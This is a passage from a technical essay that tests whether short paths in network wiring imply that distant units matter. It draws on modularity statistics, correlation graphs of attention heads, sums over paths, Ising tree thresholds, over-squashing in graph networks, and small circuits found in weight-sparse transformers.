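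A search over all possible divisions finds apparent modules even in randomly wired graphs, because there are so many divisions that some have unusually few lines between groups by chance. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that the best modularity score for a large random graph of average degree c is of order 1/√c. They cite an earlier prediction of 0.97/√c, which gives 0.34 for degree 8. According to *Modularity of random intersection graphs* (2025), the same order holds when every unit has the same degree, as in the random graph of 4,096 units.

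McDiarmid and Skerman therefore recommend that, at a minimum, a division should score higher than a typical random graph with the same density of lines. They also show that changing a few lines hardly affects the best score but can change which division achieves it, so two analysts could agree on how modular a network is and still disagree about its modules.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a graph has separate parts either. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* reports high modularity for low-dimensional lattices as well as for random graphs. Dividing the 64 by 64 grid with diagonals into sixteen square blocks gives a Q of 0.85, compared with 0.34 for a random graph. But every position in the grid is like every other, so the borders between blocks could go anywhere. The score is high because grid regions generally have small boundaries, not because the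 grid has a particular set of modules.

### When modular wiring produces specialised parts

Even where the modules are real, they may not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small recurrent networks from two modules. Each module had dense connections inside it, and a chosen fraction p of the possible connections ran between the two. Each module received an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits, and which one depended on whether the two were both odd or both even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. For this design

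Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

with a maximum of 0.5 when nothing crosses.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate reader to identify each digit from a module's activity, removed a module to see which digit performance fell on, and checked how similar a module's activity remained when only the other digit changed. With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even at Q above 0.4, where less than a tenth of all connections cross between modules, and it rose sharply only near the maximum Q. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the work, used 100 neurons per module, and two of the three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. At that point fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections ran in each direction between the modules, although one bit would have been enough for the task.

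Specialisation also increased when the modules had fewer neurons or received separate inputs, and it disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. While the network was running, it dropped as soon as the modules exchanged signals over many connections. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar lack of specialisation in recurrent networks with two independent things to remember. Neurons in these networks responded to a mixture of both unless training also penalised shared information between two groups of neurons. With that penalty, the groups specialised in function before their wiring separated.

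These results count against inferring functional modules from a wiring diagram. In the random graph of degree 8, at least 17 per cent of the lines cross between any two equal halves, which limits Q for such a division to 0.33. Béna and Goodman found little specialisation at that level, but their networks were tiny, and they looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built. They cite other work in which specialised function appeared without modular wiring, so many connections between the halves of a network don't rule out functional modules.

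### Small-world graphs of attention heads

*Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched for modules in language models by comparing the activity of attention heads. For each of 400 abstract reasoning questions, the researchers recorded every head's query, the vector a head uses to determine which word positions to read from, and averaged it over the words of the answer. They then measured how closely each pair of heads' queries varied together across questions, and linked the two heads in each of the most similar 25 per cent of pairs.

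They tested whether the resulting graphs were small-world graphs, which combine short paths with tight local clusters. Their index is

SWI = (C/C_rand) × (E/E_rand)

C is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a head are also neighbours of each other. E is the average of 1 divided by the hop distance. The comparison values come from graphs with the same degrees but shuffled lines, so an index above 1 indicates more small-world structure than expected by chance.

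On the easier of two sets of questions, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B. The six models that predicted the answers better had higher indices, but they were also generally larger, so the comparison doesn't separate reasoning ability from size. In Pythia-6.9B, whose size stayed fixed, the index on the harder questions rose from 0.46 to 1.19 during training and exceeded 1 only at the last of seven checkpoints.

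The more striking result concerns individual heads. Huang and colleagues used a standard algorithm to divide each graph into communities and gave each head a bridge score:

Bridge_i = 1 − Σ (s_ik/s_i)², summed over communities k

where s_ik is the total strength of head i's lines to community k and s_i is the strength of all its lines. A head whose lines all go to one community scores close to 0. They measured importance separately, by how much the model's loss would change if the head's output were scaled up or down slightly. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3 per cent of the most important quarter of heads had low bridge scores, meaning no higher than the median, against 36.9 per cent of the rest.

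Important heads also had high core scores more often than other heads (49.4 per cent against 23.8). The core score is the share of a head's line strength that stays in its own community. These figures are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues define "high" as above the median of all heads, yet the two percentages together imply that only 30 per cent of heads are above it. That is possible only if many heads are tied at the median.

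A low bridge score doesn't establish that an interface is narrow, because these lines represent correlations rather than wiring or causation. In the six-unit network with every weight at 0.25, if A and B vary independently by the same amount, C, D, E and F all rise and fall in exact proportion to A + B. Any two of those four therefore have a correlation of 1, although C and D don't feed each other and neither do E and F. A and C are connected, but their correlation is only 0.71. An analyst who drew lines at correlations above 0.8 would find a tight module of four units and two isolated units, even though the network has no narrow interface.

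Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Introduction to correlation networks* that a correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a direct interaction, and that a symmetric measure can't show the direction of an interaction. In one of their examples, the activity of two genes on different chromosomes rises and falls together because both depend on temperature. Similarly, two attention heads in the same layer can have similar queries because they read the same information from the residual stream, even though neither receives the other's output.

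Correlation graphs also tend to look small-world however the units are wired. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, simulated 100 randomly connected units and drew a second graph from the correlations in their activity, with the same number of lines. The clustering coefficient was 0.108 in the wiring and 0.236 in the activity graph, while average path lengths were similar, at 2.16 and 2.31 hops. This gave the activity graph a small-world index of 2.04. Clustering rises because correlations are partly transitive, so if X correlates strongly with Y, and Y with Z, then X must correlate with Z. Shuffling the lines, as Huang and colleagues did for their comparison, removes this effect from the baseline but leaves it in the graph under test. The effect alone doesn't explain why the index rose during Pythia's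 training, but it makes a value above 1 weak evidence of modules.

*Untangling the brain web* (2021) shows that path length and clustering in such graphs also change with the threshold for drawing lines. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) claims that language models connect remote concepts in at most six hops, based on graphs that join words with similar internal representations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a path between the two chosen words existed in 48.5 per cent of texts at a similarity threshold of 0.75, in 7.5 per cent at 0.81 and in none at 0.85. The nodes are words in a text, so the result doesn't concern paths between units. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) found a higher small-world index in a reasoning model than in its base model, but it used graphs of reasoning steps, so its result doesn't concern paths between units either.

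Huang and colleagues went beyond correlation by using their scores to decide which weights to remove. When they removed 70 per cent of the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, sparing heads with low bridge and high core scores reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 70.7 to about 50, so the scores contain useful information about importance. But in Qwen3-8B, using the scores only to choose how much to remove from each layer worked better than using them only to choose among heads. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing which layers matter. The experiment also doesn't test whether one community can work without the others.

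A graph whose lines represent interactions between heads would be closer to the evidence required for the argument about modules. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) scores how pairs of heads interact, draws graphs from those scores, and reports that the interactions are concentrated in a subset of interconnected heads. The paper presents these graphs as an additional illustration, not as its main evidence.

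## How influence grows or fades along paths

Step 5 of the argument is that a short path between two units gives one an appreciable influence on the other. Prabhu and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish this, because it counts paths but doesn't take their weights into account. A defender of circuit research can therefore accept that every unit is a few hops from every other and reply that most of these paths carry almost no influence. This reply works for single units over a wide range of weights, but it can fail for large groups, because thousands of individually negligible influences can add up to everything a unit responds to.

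### The sum over paths

Take a network with n units in each layer and L layers of connections. Each unit feeds D randomly chosen units in the next layer and takes input from D units in the previous one. Suppose also that the network is linear, so each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. The influence of input x_i on output y_j is then

∂y_j/∂x_i = Σ w_1 w_2 … w_L, summed over all paths from i to j

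where w_1 to w_L are the weights along one path. The influence of A on E in the six-unit network was a sum of this kind with two paths.

The size of the sum depends on whether the paths reinforce or cancel one another.

1. By the corrected path count for expander layers, an average pair has D^L/n paths. Once L is well above log n/log D, nearly every pair has some.
2. If every weight equals a, with a positive, each path contributes a^L. The influence is (aD)^L/n.
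3. If each weight is +a or −a at random, each path contributes +a^L or −a^L. The product of the contributions of two different paths averages to zero, because at least one connection belongs to only one of them. The mean square of the influence is therefore the number of paths times a^(2L), and its typical size is the square root of that, (a√D)^L/√n.

With 4,096 units per layer and D = 8, log n/log D is 4. Over six layers, 262,144 paths leave each input, so an input and an output are connected by 64 paths on average, and most pairs have between 48 and 80. The table gives the resulting influences for four weight sizes. The last column is the standard deviation of an output when the inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

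| Weight size a | Equal signs, one input | Equal signs, all inputs raised by 1 | Random signs, one input | Random signs, all inputs varying independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000064 | 0.26 | 0.000008 | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | 0.00024 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 17 | 0.0005 | 0.033 |
| 0.354 | 0.125 | 512 | 0.016 | 1 |

In the first row, 64 paths join a typical input to a typical output, and raising the input by 1 still changes the output by only 0.000064. Step 5 is false for this network, even though its wiring graph has many short paths.

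### Single units and large groups

If the signs agree, each layer multiplies a signal shared by all units by a factor of aD. If the signs are random, each layer multiplies independent variation by a√D. With D = 8, a shared signal keeps its size when a = 1/8 = 0.125, and independent variation keeps its size when a = 1/√8 ≈ 0.354.

The random-sign network with a = 1/√8 shows the limits of the reply. Each input has an influence of about 1/64, so it supplies 1/4,096 of the output's variance, and all the inputs together supply all of it. If a proposed circuit uses ten inputs chosen without regard to the weights, leaving out any one of the other 4,086 loses 0.02 per cent of the variance, but leaving out all of them loses 99.8 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one because a small circuit leaves out nearly all the inputs at once.

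Smaller weights make large groups negligible too. With random signs and a = 0.2, the 4,096 inputs together give the output a standard deviation of 0.033. But a network like this hardly responds to its input, so it couldn't do much useful work. Training can preserve some signals through all the layers by making a few paths strong, as in the two-lane network, and then a small circuit can account for most of the variance. Uniform weights near the critical size also preserve signals, but then no small circuit is enough. Both kinds of network can have short paths between all units.

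The figures for random signs also assume that nobody has matched the inputs to the weights. With a = 0.2, someone who knew every influence on an output could raise the inputs with positive influence by 1 and lower the others by 1. This would move the output by roughly 1.7, about fifty times its typical variation.

Real networks aren't linear. Many contain units that output zero when their total input is negative, and a path through such a unit contributes nothing while the unit is off. If each unit is on half the time, independently of the others, each layer passes on half the mean square influence it would in a linear network. The critical weight for random signs then rises from 0.354 to 0.5, but influence still divides in the same way between single inputs and the whole group.

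### Two thresholds on a tree

Probability theorists have studied the same competition between fading signals and multiplying paths. Mossel, in *Survey*, a review of information flow on trees, considers a root that takes the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each child copies its parent's value with probability 1 − ε and takes the opposite value otherwise. This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. A parameter β measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and

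tanh β = 1 − 2ε

Here tanh β, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between neighbours. Units L steps apart have a correlation of (tanh β)^L, so tanh β corresponds to the weight a. A unit with d neighbours receives a value from one and passes its own to the other d − 1, so d − 1 corresponds to D.

The uniqueness threshold is

(d − 1) tanh β = 1

Up to this threshold, no arrangement of values at a great distance affects the root, even one chosen to do so. Mossel explains why the root and distant units stop affecting each other by comparing two copies of the tree that start with different values at the root. The copies can be generated so that if they differ at a unit, they also differ at each of its children with probability tanh β. The difference therefore passes to (d − 1) tanh β children on average. If that number is at most 1, the difference eventually dies out.

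The reconstruction threshold is

(d − 1) tanh²β = 1

Above this threshold, the values of all the units at a given distance together carry information about the root, however great the distance. Mossel's proof adds up the values at distance L, and their sum averages plus or minus [(d − 1) tanh β]^L, depending on the root. Above the threshold, the random spread of the sum is of the same order as this average, so a majority vote of the distant units predicts the root better than chance. Below the threshold, the spread is of order (d − 1)^(L/2) and far exceeds the average. No other method succeeds there either, because the units at distance L together carry at most the sum of the information in each unit. Each unit's information is proportional to (tanh β)^(2L), so the sum shrinks in proportion to [(d − 1) tanh²β]^L.

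For d = 8, the thresholds are at tanh β = 0.143 and 0.378, where a child differs from its parent 43 and 31 per cent of the time. Suppose tanh β is 0.3, between the two thresholds, and every unit has seven children. A unit ten steps below the root has a correlation of 0.000006 with it, and there are 282 million units at that distance. If someone sets them all to +1, the root is +1 with a probability of about 98.5 per cent, and moving the intervention farther away makes almost no difference. If the model generates their values without intervention, they provide at most 0.007 bits of information about the root, out of a possible 1 bit.

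*Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008) distinguishes between some configuration of distant units being informative and a typical one being informative. According to *On the Purity of the free boundary condition Potts measure* (2008), typical signals carry no information between the root and the boundary below the reconstruction threshold.

Each threshold therefore gives a limited guarantee:

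- Below the uniqueness threshold, distant units don't matter even under deliberate manipulation, but near ones still can.
- Above the uniqueness threshold, some distant arrangement matters, but it may be one that almost never occurs.
- Below the reconstruction threshold, typical distant values reveal nothing in the limit, but chosen values may still control the root.
- Above the reconstruction threshold, distant units are informative as a group, although the correlation of each one with the root still fades to zero.

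The distinction matters when researchers set many internal values by hand, because they may create combinations that the network never produces on ordinary inputs. Large effects in such an experiment don't necessarily mean that the same units matter in normal operation.

These guarantees also describe what happens as distance grows without limit, while units in an expander are only a few hops apart. At tanh β = 0.3, a typical level reveals at most 0.11 bits at four steps and 0.007 bits at ten. More than half of all pairs in the random graph of 4,096 units are within four hops of each other, so an analyst can't assume that signals in a graph of that size travel far enough to fade.

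The exact reconstruction threshold also depends on the units having two values. According to *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models*, reconstruction in symmetric models with five or more values can be possible at weaker couplings than the corresponding formula indicates.

### When the branches rejoin

A tree has only one path between any two units, but in an expander the branches leading out from a unit soon meet. In *Reconstruction for models on random graphs*, Gerschenfeld and Montanari (2007) asked whether, as the graph grows, knowing the states of all the units at least t hops from a given unit still provides information about that unit, however large t is.

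When reconstruction becomes possible depends on the signs of the connections. If all neighbours tend to agree, reconstruction on a random regular graph becomes possible once (d − 1) tanh β exceeds 1, which is the tree's uniqueness threshold. If half the connections, chosen at random, favour disagreement, reconstruction becomes possible only at the tree's reconstruction threshold. Gerschenfeld and Montanari proved the second result for random graphs whose degrees vary, with the average degree in place of d − 1. *Broadcasting with Random Matrices* (2023) extends the study of reconstruction to a wider class of random couplings on trees and relates the results to random graphs.

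The table compares the cases for an average of seven onward connections per unit.

| tanh β | Chosen distant values on a tree | Typical distant values on a tree | Typical distant values, random graph, equal signs | Typical distant values, random graph, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.143 | no effect | uninformative | uninformative | uninformative |
| 0.143 to 0.378 | can control the root | uninformative | informative | uninformative |
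| above 0.378 | can control the root | informative | informative | informative |

These are the two scalings of the linear network again, (aD)^L for equal signs and (a√D)^L for random ones. In the middle row, the tree and the equal-sign graph behave differently even though they look the same around any one unit. At tanh β = 0.3, about 99 per cent of the units in a large random graph of degree 8 take the same value. One can therefore tell the majority value from distant units, and that is nearly enough to predict any particular unit.

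In *Fixed-magnetization Ising on random graphs up to reconstruction*, Gheissari, Perkins and Yap (2025) fixed the average value over the whole graph, so the majority could no longer vary. They proved that, below the reconstruction threshold, the values around a typical unit follow the same distribution as on a suitable tree. If the average is fixed at zero, this is the tree distribution in which typical distant values give no information about the root. So between the two thresholds, the average over all units accounts for the long-range dependence. This is a favourable case for an analyst, who could replace everything far away with that one number.

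The Ising results don't transfer directly to trained networks. Neighbours in the Ising model affect each other symmetrically and at random, while signals in most neural networks run in one direction and follow fixed rules. The results still refute the general claim that short paths force distant units to matter, because the same graph can be on either side of a threshold, depending on the strength and signs of its connections.

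### Over-squashing in graph neural networks

Graph neural networks provide some evidence from trained systems, because their designers know the graph and can vary it. Each node holds a vector, and in every layer it combines that vector with those of its neighbours. A node needs at least r layers to receive information from a node r hops away. The number of messages it has to compress into a vector of fixed size can grow exponentially with r. Researchers call the resulting loss of sensitivity to distant nodes over-squashing.

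Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extend a bound by Topping and colleagues on the derivative of one node's vector with respect to another's initial vector. After m layers,

‖∂h_v^(m)/∂h_u^(0)‖ ≤ (c_σ w p)^m × (S^m)_vu

The first factor describes the model and contains the maximum slope of the nonlinear function (c_σ), the largest weight (w), and the number of entries in each vector (p). The second factor describes the graph. S is a matrix of the fixed strengths with which nodes mix their neighbours' vectors with their own, and (S^m)_vu adds up the products of those strengths over all m-step walks between the two nodes. This sum leaves out the learned weights, so it can't account for cancellation. The bound can therefore prove that the influence is small, but not that it is large.

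In three test graphs, the second factor differs greatly for pairs of nodes at the same distance. Di Giovanni and colleagues give it for a ring, a ring with extra cross-links, and a densely connected group attached to a chain:

- crossed ring: (3/2)^(−(r − 1))
- ring: 2^(−(r − 1))
- group and chain: 2^(−(r − 2))/(r√(r − 2))

At ten hops these come to 0.026 for the crossed ring, 0.002 for the ring and 0.00014 for the group and chain, so the crossed ring allows almost 190 times as much influence as the group and chain. The researchers then trained four kinds of graph network to copy a label from one node to another. The group and chain was consistently the hardest, followed by the ring and then the crossed ring, an ordering that hop distance alone can't explain.

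Wider vectors helped the networks copy labels over longer distances. But Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that greater width and larger weights increase sensitivity everywhere, so nearby nodes still have far more influence on average than distant ones. Adding many more layers doesn't generally solve the problem either, because the training signal can then shrink exponentially with depth.

They also replace hop distance with commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one node to another and back. Commute time divided by twice the number of lines is the effective resistance, the electrical resistance between the nodes if every line is a one-ohm resistor. Adding parallel routes lowers it, even when they are no shorter than the existing ones. *Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, describes a related bound by Black and colleagues that also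 uses effective resistance.

Expanders do well by this measure. The effective resistance between any two nodes stays below a fixed limit however large the graph becomes, and so does Di Giovanni and colleagues' bound on the obstruction between them. Deac and colleagues recommend expanders for avoiding over-squashing. They acknowledge that an expander looks like a tree around each node, and that information from a tree would grow exponentially with distance, but note that the resemblance lasts only up to a distance of order log n.

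This seems to support step 5, but the measure of obstruction is relative. It compares a node's sensitivity to another node's earlier value with its sensitivity to its own earlier value, then adds up the differences over the layers. Low obstruction can mean that the node has become almost equally insensitive to both. If every unit in the random graph of 4,096 repeatedly averages its neighbours' values with its own, each unit eventually contributes only about 1/4,096 to every other unit's value, even though no pair is badly connected.

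Effective resistance is also nearly as uniform as hop distance in this graph. It averages 0.25 between direct neighbours and is about 0.29 between distant units, so even this better measure of the wiring doesn't recover a useful geometry. Di Giovanni and colleagues also assume that a node weights all its neighbours equally, apart from an adjustment for their degrees. They note that networks with learned connection strengths could reduce over-squashing by ignoring irrelevant neighbours, or worsen it by ignoring relevant ones.

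### Mixing time and fidelity

Commute time requires a random walk that can return to its starting node, but signals in a feedforward network never return. *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for graphs in which every connection runs from a node to itself or to a later node. The paper's nodes are items in a sequence, such as words in a text, but the definitions apply to any graph of this kind with a single final node.

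Averaged mixing time measures how quickly a random walker reaches the final node if it follows each outgoing connection of its current node with equal probability. It is roughly the number of steps after which a walker from an average starting point has a three-quarters chance of having reached that node.

Fidelity measures how much of a node's value arrives. Each node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its inputs, and the fidelity of node i after t steps is the coefficient of i's starting value in the final node's average. Since this coefficient can rise and then fall, Vitvitskyi and colleagues take its highest value over time for each node, and then the lowest of these values over all nodes:

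minimax fidelity = min over i of max over t of (Δ^t)_τi

where τ is the final node and Δ is the matrix that performs one round of averaging.

Speed and fidelity can conflict. In a chain of 4,096 nodes, where each node receives only its own value and the previous node's, the mixing time is about 6,144 steps. If every node receives input from all earlier nodes, the mixing time is at most 26 steps. But the fully connected graph, which has the shortest possible paths, averages everything at once, so each node has a very small share. Its minimax fidelity is 1/4,096, and the chain's is about 36 times that.

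Vitvitskyi and colleagues also made feedforward graphs from ordinary expanders by ordering the nodes randomly and pointing every line forwards. These did worse than the fully connected graph on both measures. They suggest this is probably because the construction assigns inputs without regard to position, while nodes near the end of the sequence lose fidelity quickly. A critic therefore cannot show that signals travel well through a wiring graph just by showing that it is an expander when direction is ignored.

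Expanders worked better in a layered arrangement. The researchers used FunSearch, an automated search method, to find a design that divides the nodes into about log n blocks. Their final version connects successive blocks by random expanders and repeats the pattern inside each block. They proved that its mixing time grows only as a power of log n, under a condition on how many connections leave each block. They also measured a higher fidelity than in the fully connected graph. In tests on finding the largest item, finding the second largest, and deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, this design generally did best among the sparse graphs.

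The last of these tasks, known as parity, shows that low fidelity doesn't prove low influence in a trained network. Changing any single digit changes the correct answer, so every input to a network that computes parity must be able to reverse its output. Fidelity is based on plain averaging, which would give each input only a small share, but learned weights and nonlinear units can amplify that share.

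### A distance built from influence

An analyst can avoid these problems by measuring distance with influence itself. One way is to start with the share

s(u→v) = σ_u² × E[(∂v/∂u)²] / σ_v²

where σ_u and σ_v are the standard deviations of the two units over a set of inputs, and E is the average over the same inputs. If u is one of several independent inputs to a linear network, s is the share of v's variance that u supplies. The distance is then

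d(u→v) = −½ ln s(u→v)

The distance is 0 if u accounts for all the variance and infinite if u has no influence. Scaling by the standard deviations keeps the distance the same when a unit is measured on a different scale.

In the two-lane network with independent inputs of equal variance, A's influence distance is 0.0 to both C and E, 5.7 to D and 5.0 to F. This groups the units by lane, whereas hop distance groups them by layer, with C and D at 1 and E and F at 2. When all eight weights are 0.25, A's influence distance to C, D, E and F is 0.35 in each case, which correctly reflects the absence of a boundary between lanes.

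This is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because it has a direction and can be negative between internal units whose values are strongly correlated. It can also violate the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If two paths from A to E cancel exactly, the distance from A to E is infinite, even though A is close to C and C is close to E. An analyst could restore the rule by giving each connection a non-negative length based on its weight and taking the shortest route, but the resulting distance would ignore cancellation and the cumulative effect of many weak paths.

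An influence-based distance also does not guarantee that a network has useful geometry. In the random-sign network with a = 1/√8, the distance between units joined by a path grows by about 1.04 per layer, reaching 4.16 after four layers. By then an input reaches a large part of the layer, and the typical distance stays at 4.16 however many layers follow. The measure separates units in different parts of a network only if training has made the influences uneven.

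A group of units can also be much closer to an output than the distances between individual pairs suggest. Each of the 4,096 inputs is about 4.16 from a given output, but the shares of independent inputs add up in a linear network, so the inputs as a group are at distance 0. To justify ignoring everything outside a circuit, an analyst would need the distance from the whole outside group.

The pairwise distances take little computation in small networks. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, finds the influence of all earlier units on one output in a single backward sweep. The six-layer example has 196,608 connections, so the sweeps for all 4,096 outputs take about 805 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. For a nonlinear network, the analyst must repeat the sweeps for each input included in the average.

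The computation required rises quickly with the number of units. In a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 channels, treating each channel after each layer as a unit gives 131,072 units per word position. Finding all the distances within one position over 1,000 inputs would take about 131 million sweeps and produce 8.6 billion distances. Using attention heads as units takes much less computation. In a model with 32 heads in each of 32 layers, ablating every head once and recording the change in all later heads takes 1,024 runs per input.

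Ablation also captures large changes that a derivative can miss, but in a nonlinear network the results for single units don't determine the results for groups. Testing every pair of 1,024 heads would take 523,776 runs per input, and testing every possible group would take 2^1,024. An analyst can still test one group, such as all the heads outside a proposed circuit, in a single run per input.

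## How many connections trained networks use

The reply that most paths carry little influence needs testing on trained networks, because it depends on the weights. Some researchers have forced nearly all of a model's weights to zero during training and then looked for small circuits in what was left. Others have measured how much of an ordinary language model's computation they could remove before its predictions changed. The sparse models contain small circuits even though their units are probably only a few hops apart. The results for ordinary models are less clear, partly because they vary with the method and the choice of units.

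### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which OpenAI researchers trained small language models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

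They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines the code that can follow its name. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

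The units in these circuits are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and the points where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two units is an edge. The researchers removed units by mean ablation, which fixes a unit's value at its average over the training text. They searched for circuits by giving every unit an on-off switch and adjusting the switches to keep both the loss and the number of units low.

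The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers counted edges. Their search removed units rather than edges, and they counted every nonzero weight between the remaining units. If ten residual channels feed ten neurons in a dense model, that adds 100 edges to the circuit, even if only ten matter.

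The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Both write to the residual stream. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The layers in between are not part of the circuit. Because of the residual stream, hop locality does not help find a circuit like this.

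Although the circuit is causally sparse, its four main components (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Similarly, most connections from a small group of units in an expander lead outside the group. The researchers were still optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

They were less optimistic about two other circuits. One decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by counting how deeply the lists are nested. Its six channels have 283 edges, and components that the researchers left out of their simplified account add another 1,217. The other circuit tracks a variable's type and has seven channels with 100 edges. The researchers chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, so other circuits may well have wider interfaces.

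Knowing the bracket circuit did let researchers predict a failure. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### Short paths in the same models

The published sizes of these models allow a rough estimate of how far apart their units are, though the researchers did not make this estimate themselves. Most of their experiments used 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, a neuron reads from about 2 of those channels and writes to about 2. If these models have four neurons per channel in each layer, as GPT-2 does, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and each channel feeds about 8 of them.

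A signal in one channel can then reach 8 × 2 = 16 other channels through the neurons of one layer, and it also stays in its own channel. It therefore spreads by a factor of g = 17 per layer until the routes begin to overlap. If the connections are random and evenly spread, the share of the n channels that it can reach after k layers is about

1 − exp(−g^k/n)

The training procedure was designed to leave every neuron with at least 4 nonzero weights, which is more than the 2 calculated above, so the published figures probably describe different models. With 4 inputs and 4 outputs per neuron, g rises to 65. With 2 inputs and 2 outputs but only 2,048 neurons per layer, it falls to 5. The table gives the share of channels within reach in each case.

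| Layers passed | 8,192 neurons, 2 inputs and 2 outputs each | 8,192 neurons, 4 inputs and 4 outputs each | 2,048 neurons, 2 inputs and 2 outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 100% | 6% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 78% |

A signal can reach most of the channels within two to five layers, and the models have at least eight layers. If direction doesn't matter, as in the definition of hop distance, almost any two channels are at most four hops apart. Attention heads would add more paths. The components of the three circuits described above also have more connections than the estimate assumes, with averages between 10 and 47.

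The estimate's weakest assumption is that the wiring is random. Training may have concentrated the connections on a few channels, and the researchers report that it left many neurons inactive. They have published the weights, so anyone could replace the estimate with a measurement.

If the estimate is roughly right, nine edges can be enough for a task in a network where short paths join nearly all the units. This contradicts part of step 7 of the argument, the claim that networks without hop locality can't have causal sparsity. The six-unit network showed that hop locality and causal sparsity are logically independent, and these models show it in networks that learned a real task.

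### What single weights do

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of individual weights that hold across all the text a model processes. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for recognising those places. In a model trained on simple stories, for instance, zeroing one weight changed predictions most around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

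To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss)/(loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002. The recovery is then 0.8, because 0.008 of the 0.010 increase has been undone. As a control, the weight was also restored only where the rule did not apply, which should repair very little. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight there repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only in the rest of the text repaired at most 25 per cent.

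The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed, first on the text used to write the rule and then on a stricter test with ten new samples. The weights came from the blocks of neurons in four models.

| Model | Same text | Stricter test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
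| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better on the stricter test, but at least 85 per cent of their nonzero weights still fail it. A rule also describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

Effect sizes are more relevant to influence. The sparse models have many weights whose removal changes the loss by 0.0001 or more, and about a quarter of these passed the stricter test. The dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large. This agrees with the reply that single connections in ordinary models have little influence. But the dense models work, so their weights must have large effects in combination.

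### From sparse training to ordinary models

Training a model to be sparse doesn't show that ordinary models are sparse. The OpenAI researchers changed the training because dense models are hard to analyze. They found that making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its ability, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Some of that extra computation is needed because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, but the loss of ability suggests that the extra weights in a dense model contribute to what it can do.

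The researchers made a preliminary attempt to connect sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate each model's activity into the other's at every stage. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These experiments suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along some direction, but they don't show that it computes the type with few connections.

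Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from ordinary models instead. They replaced a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

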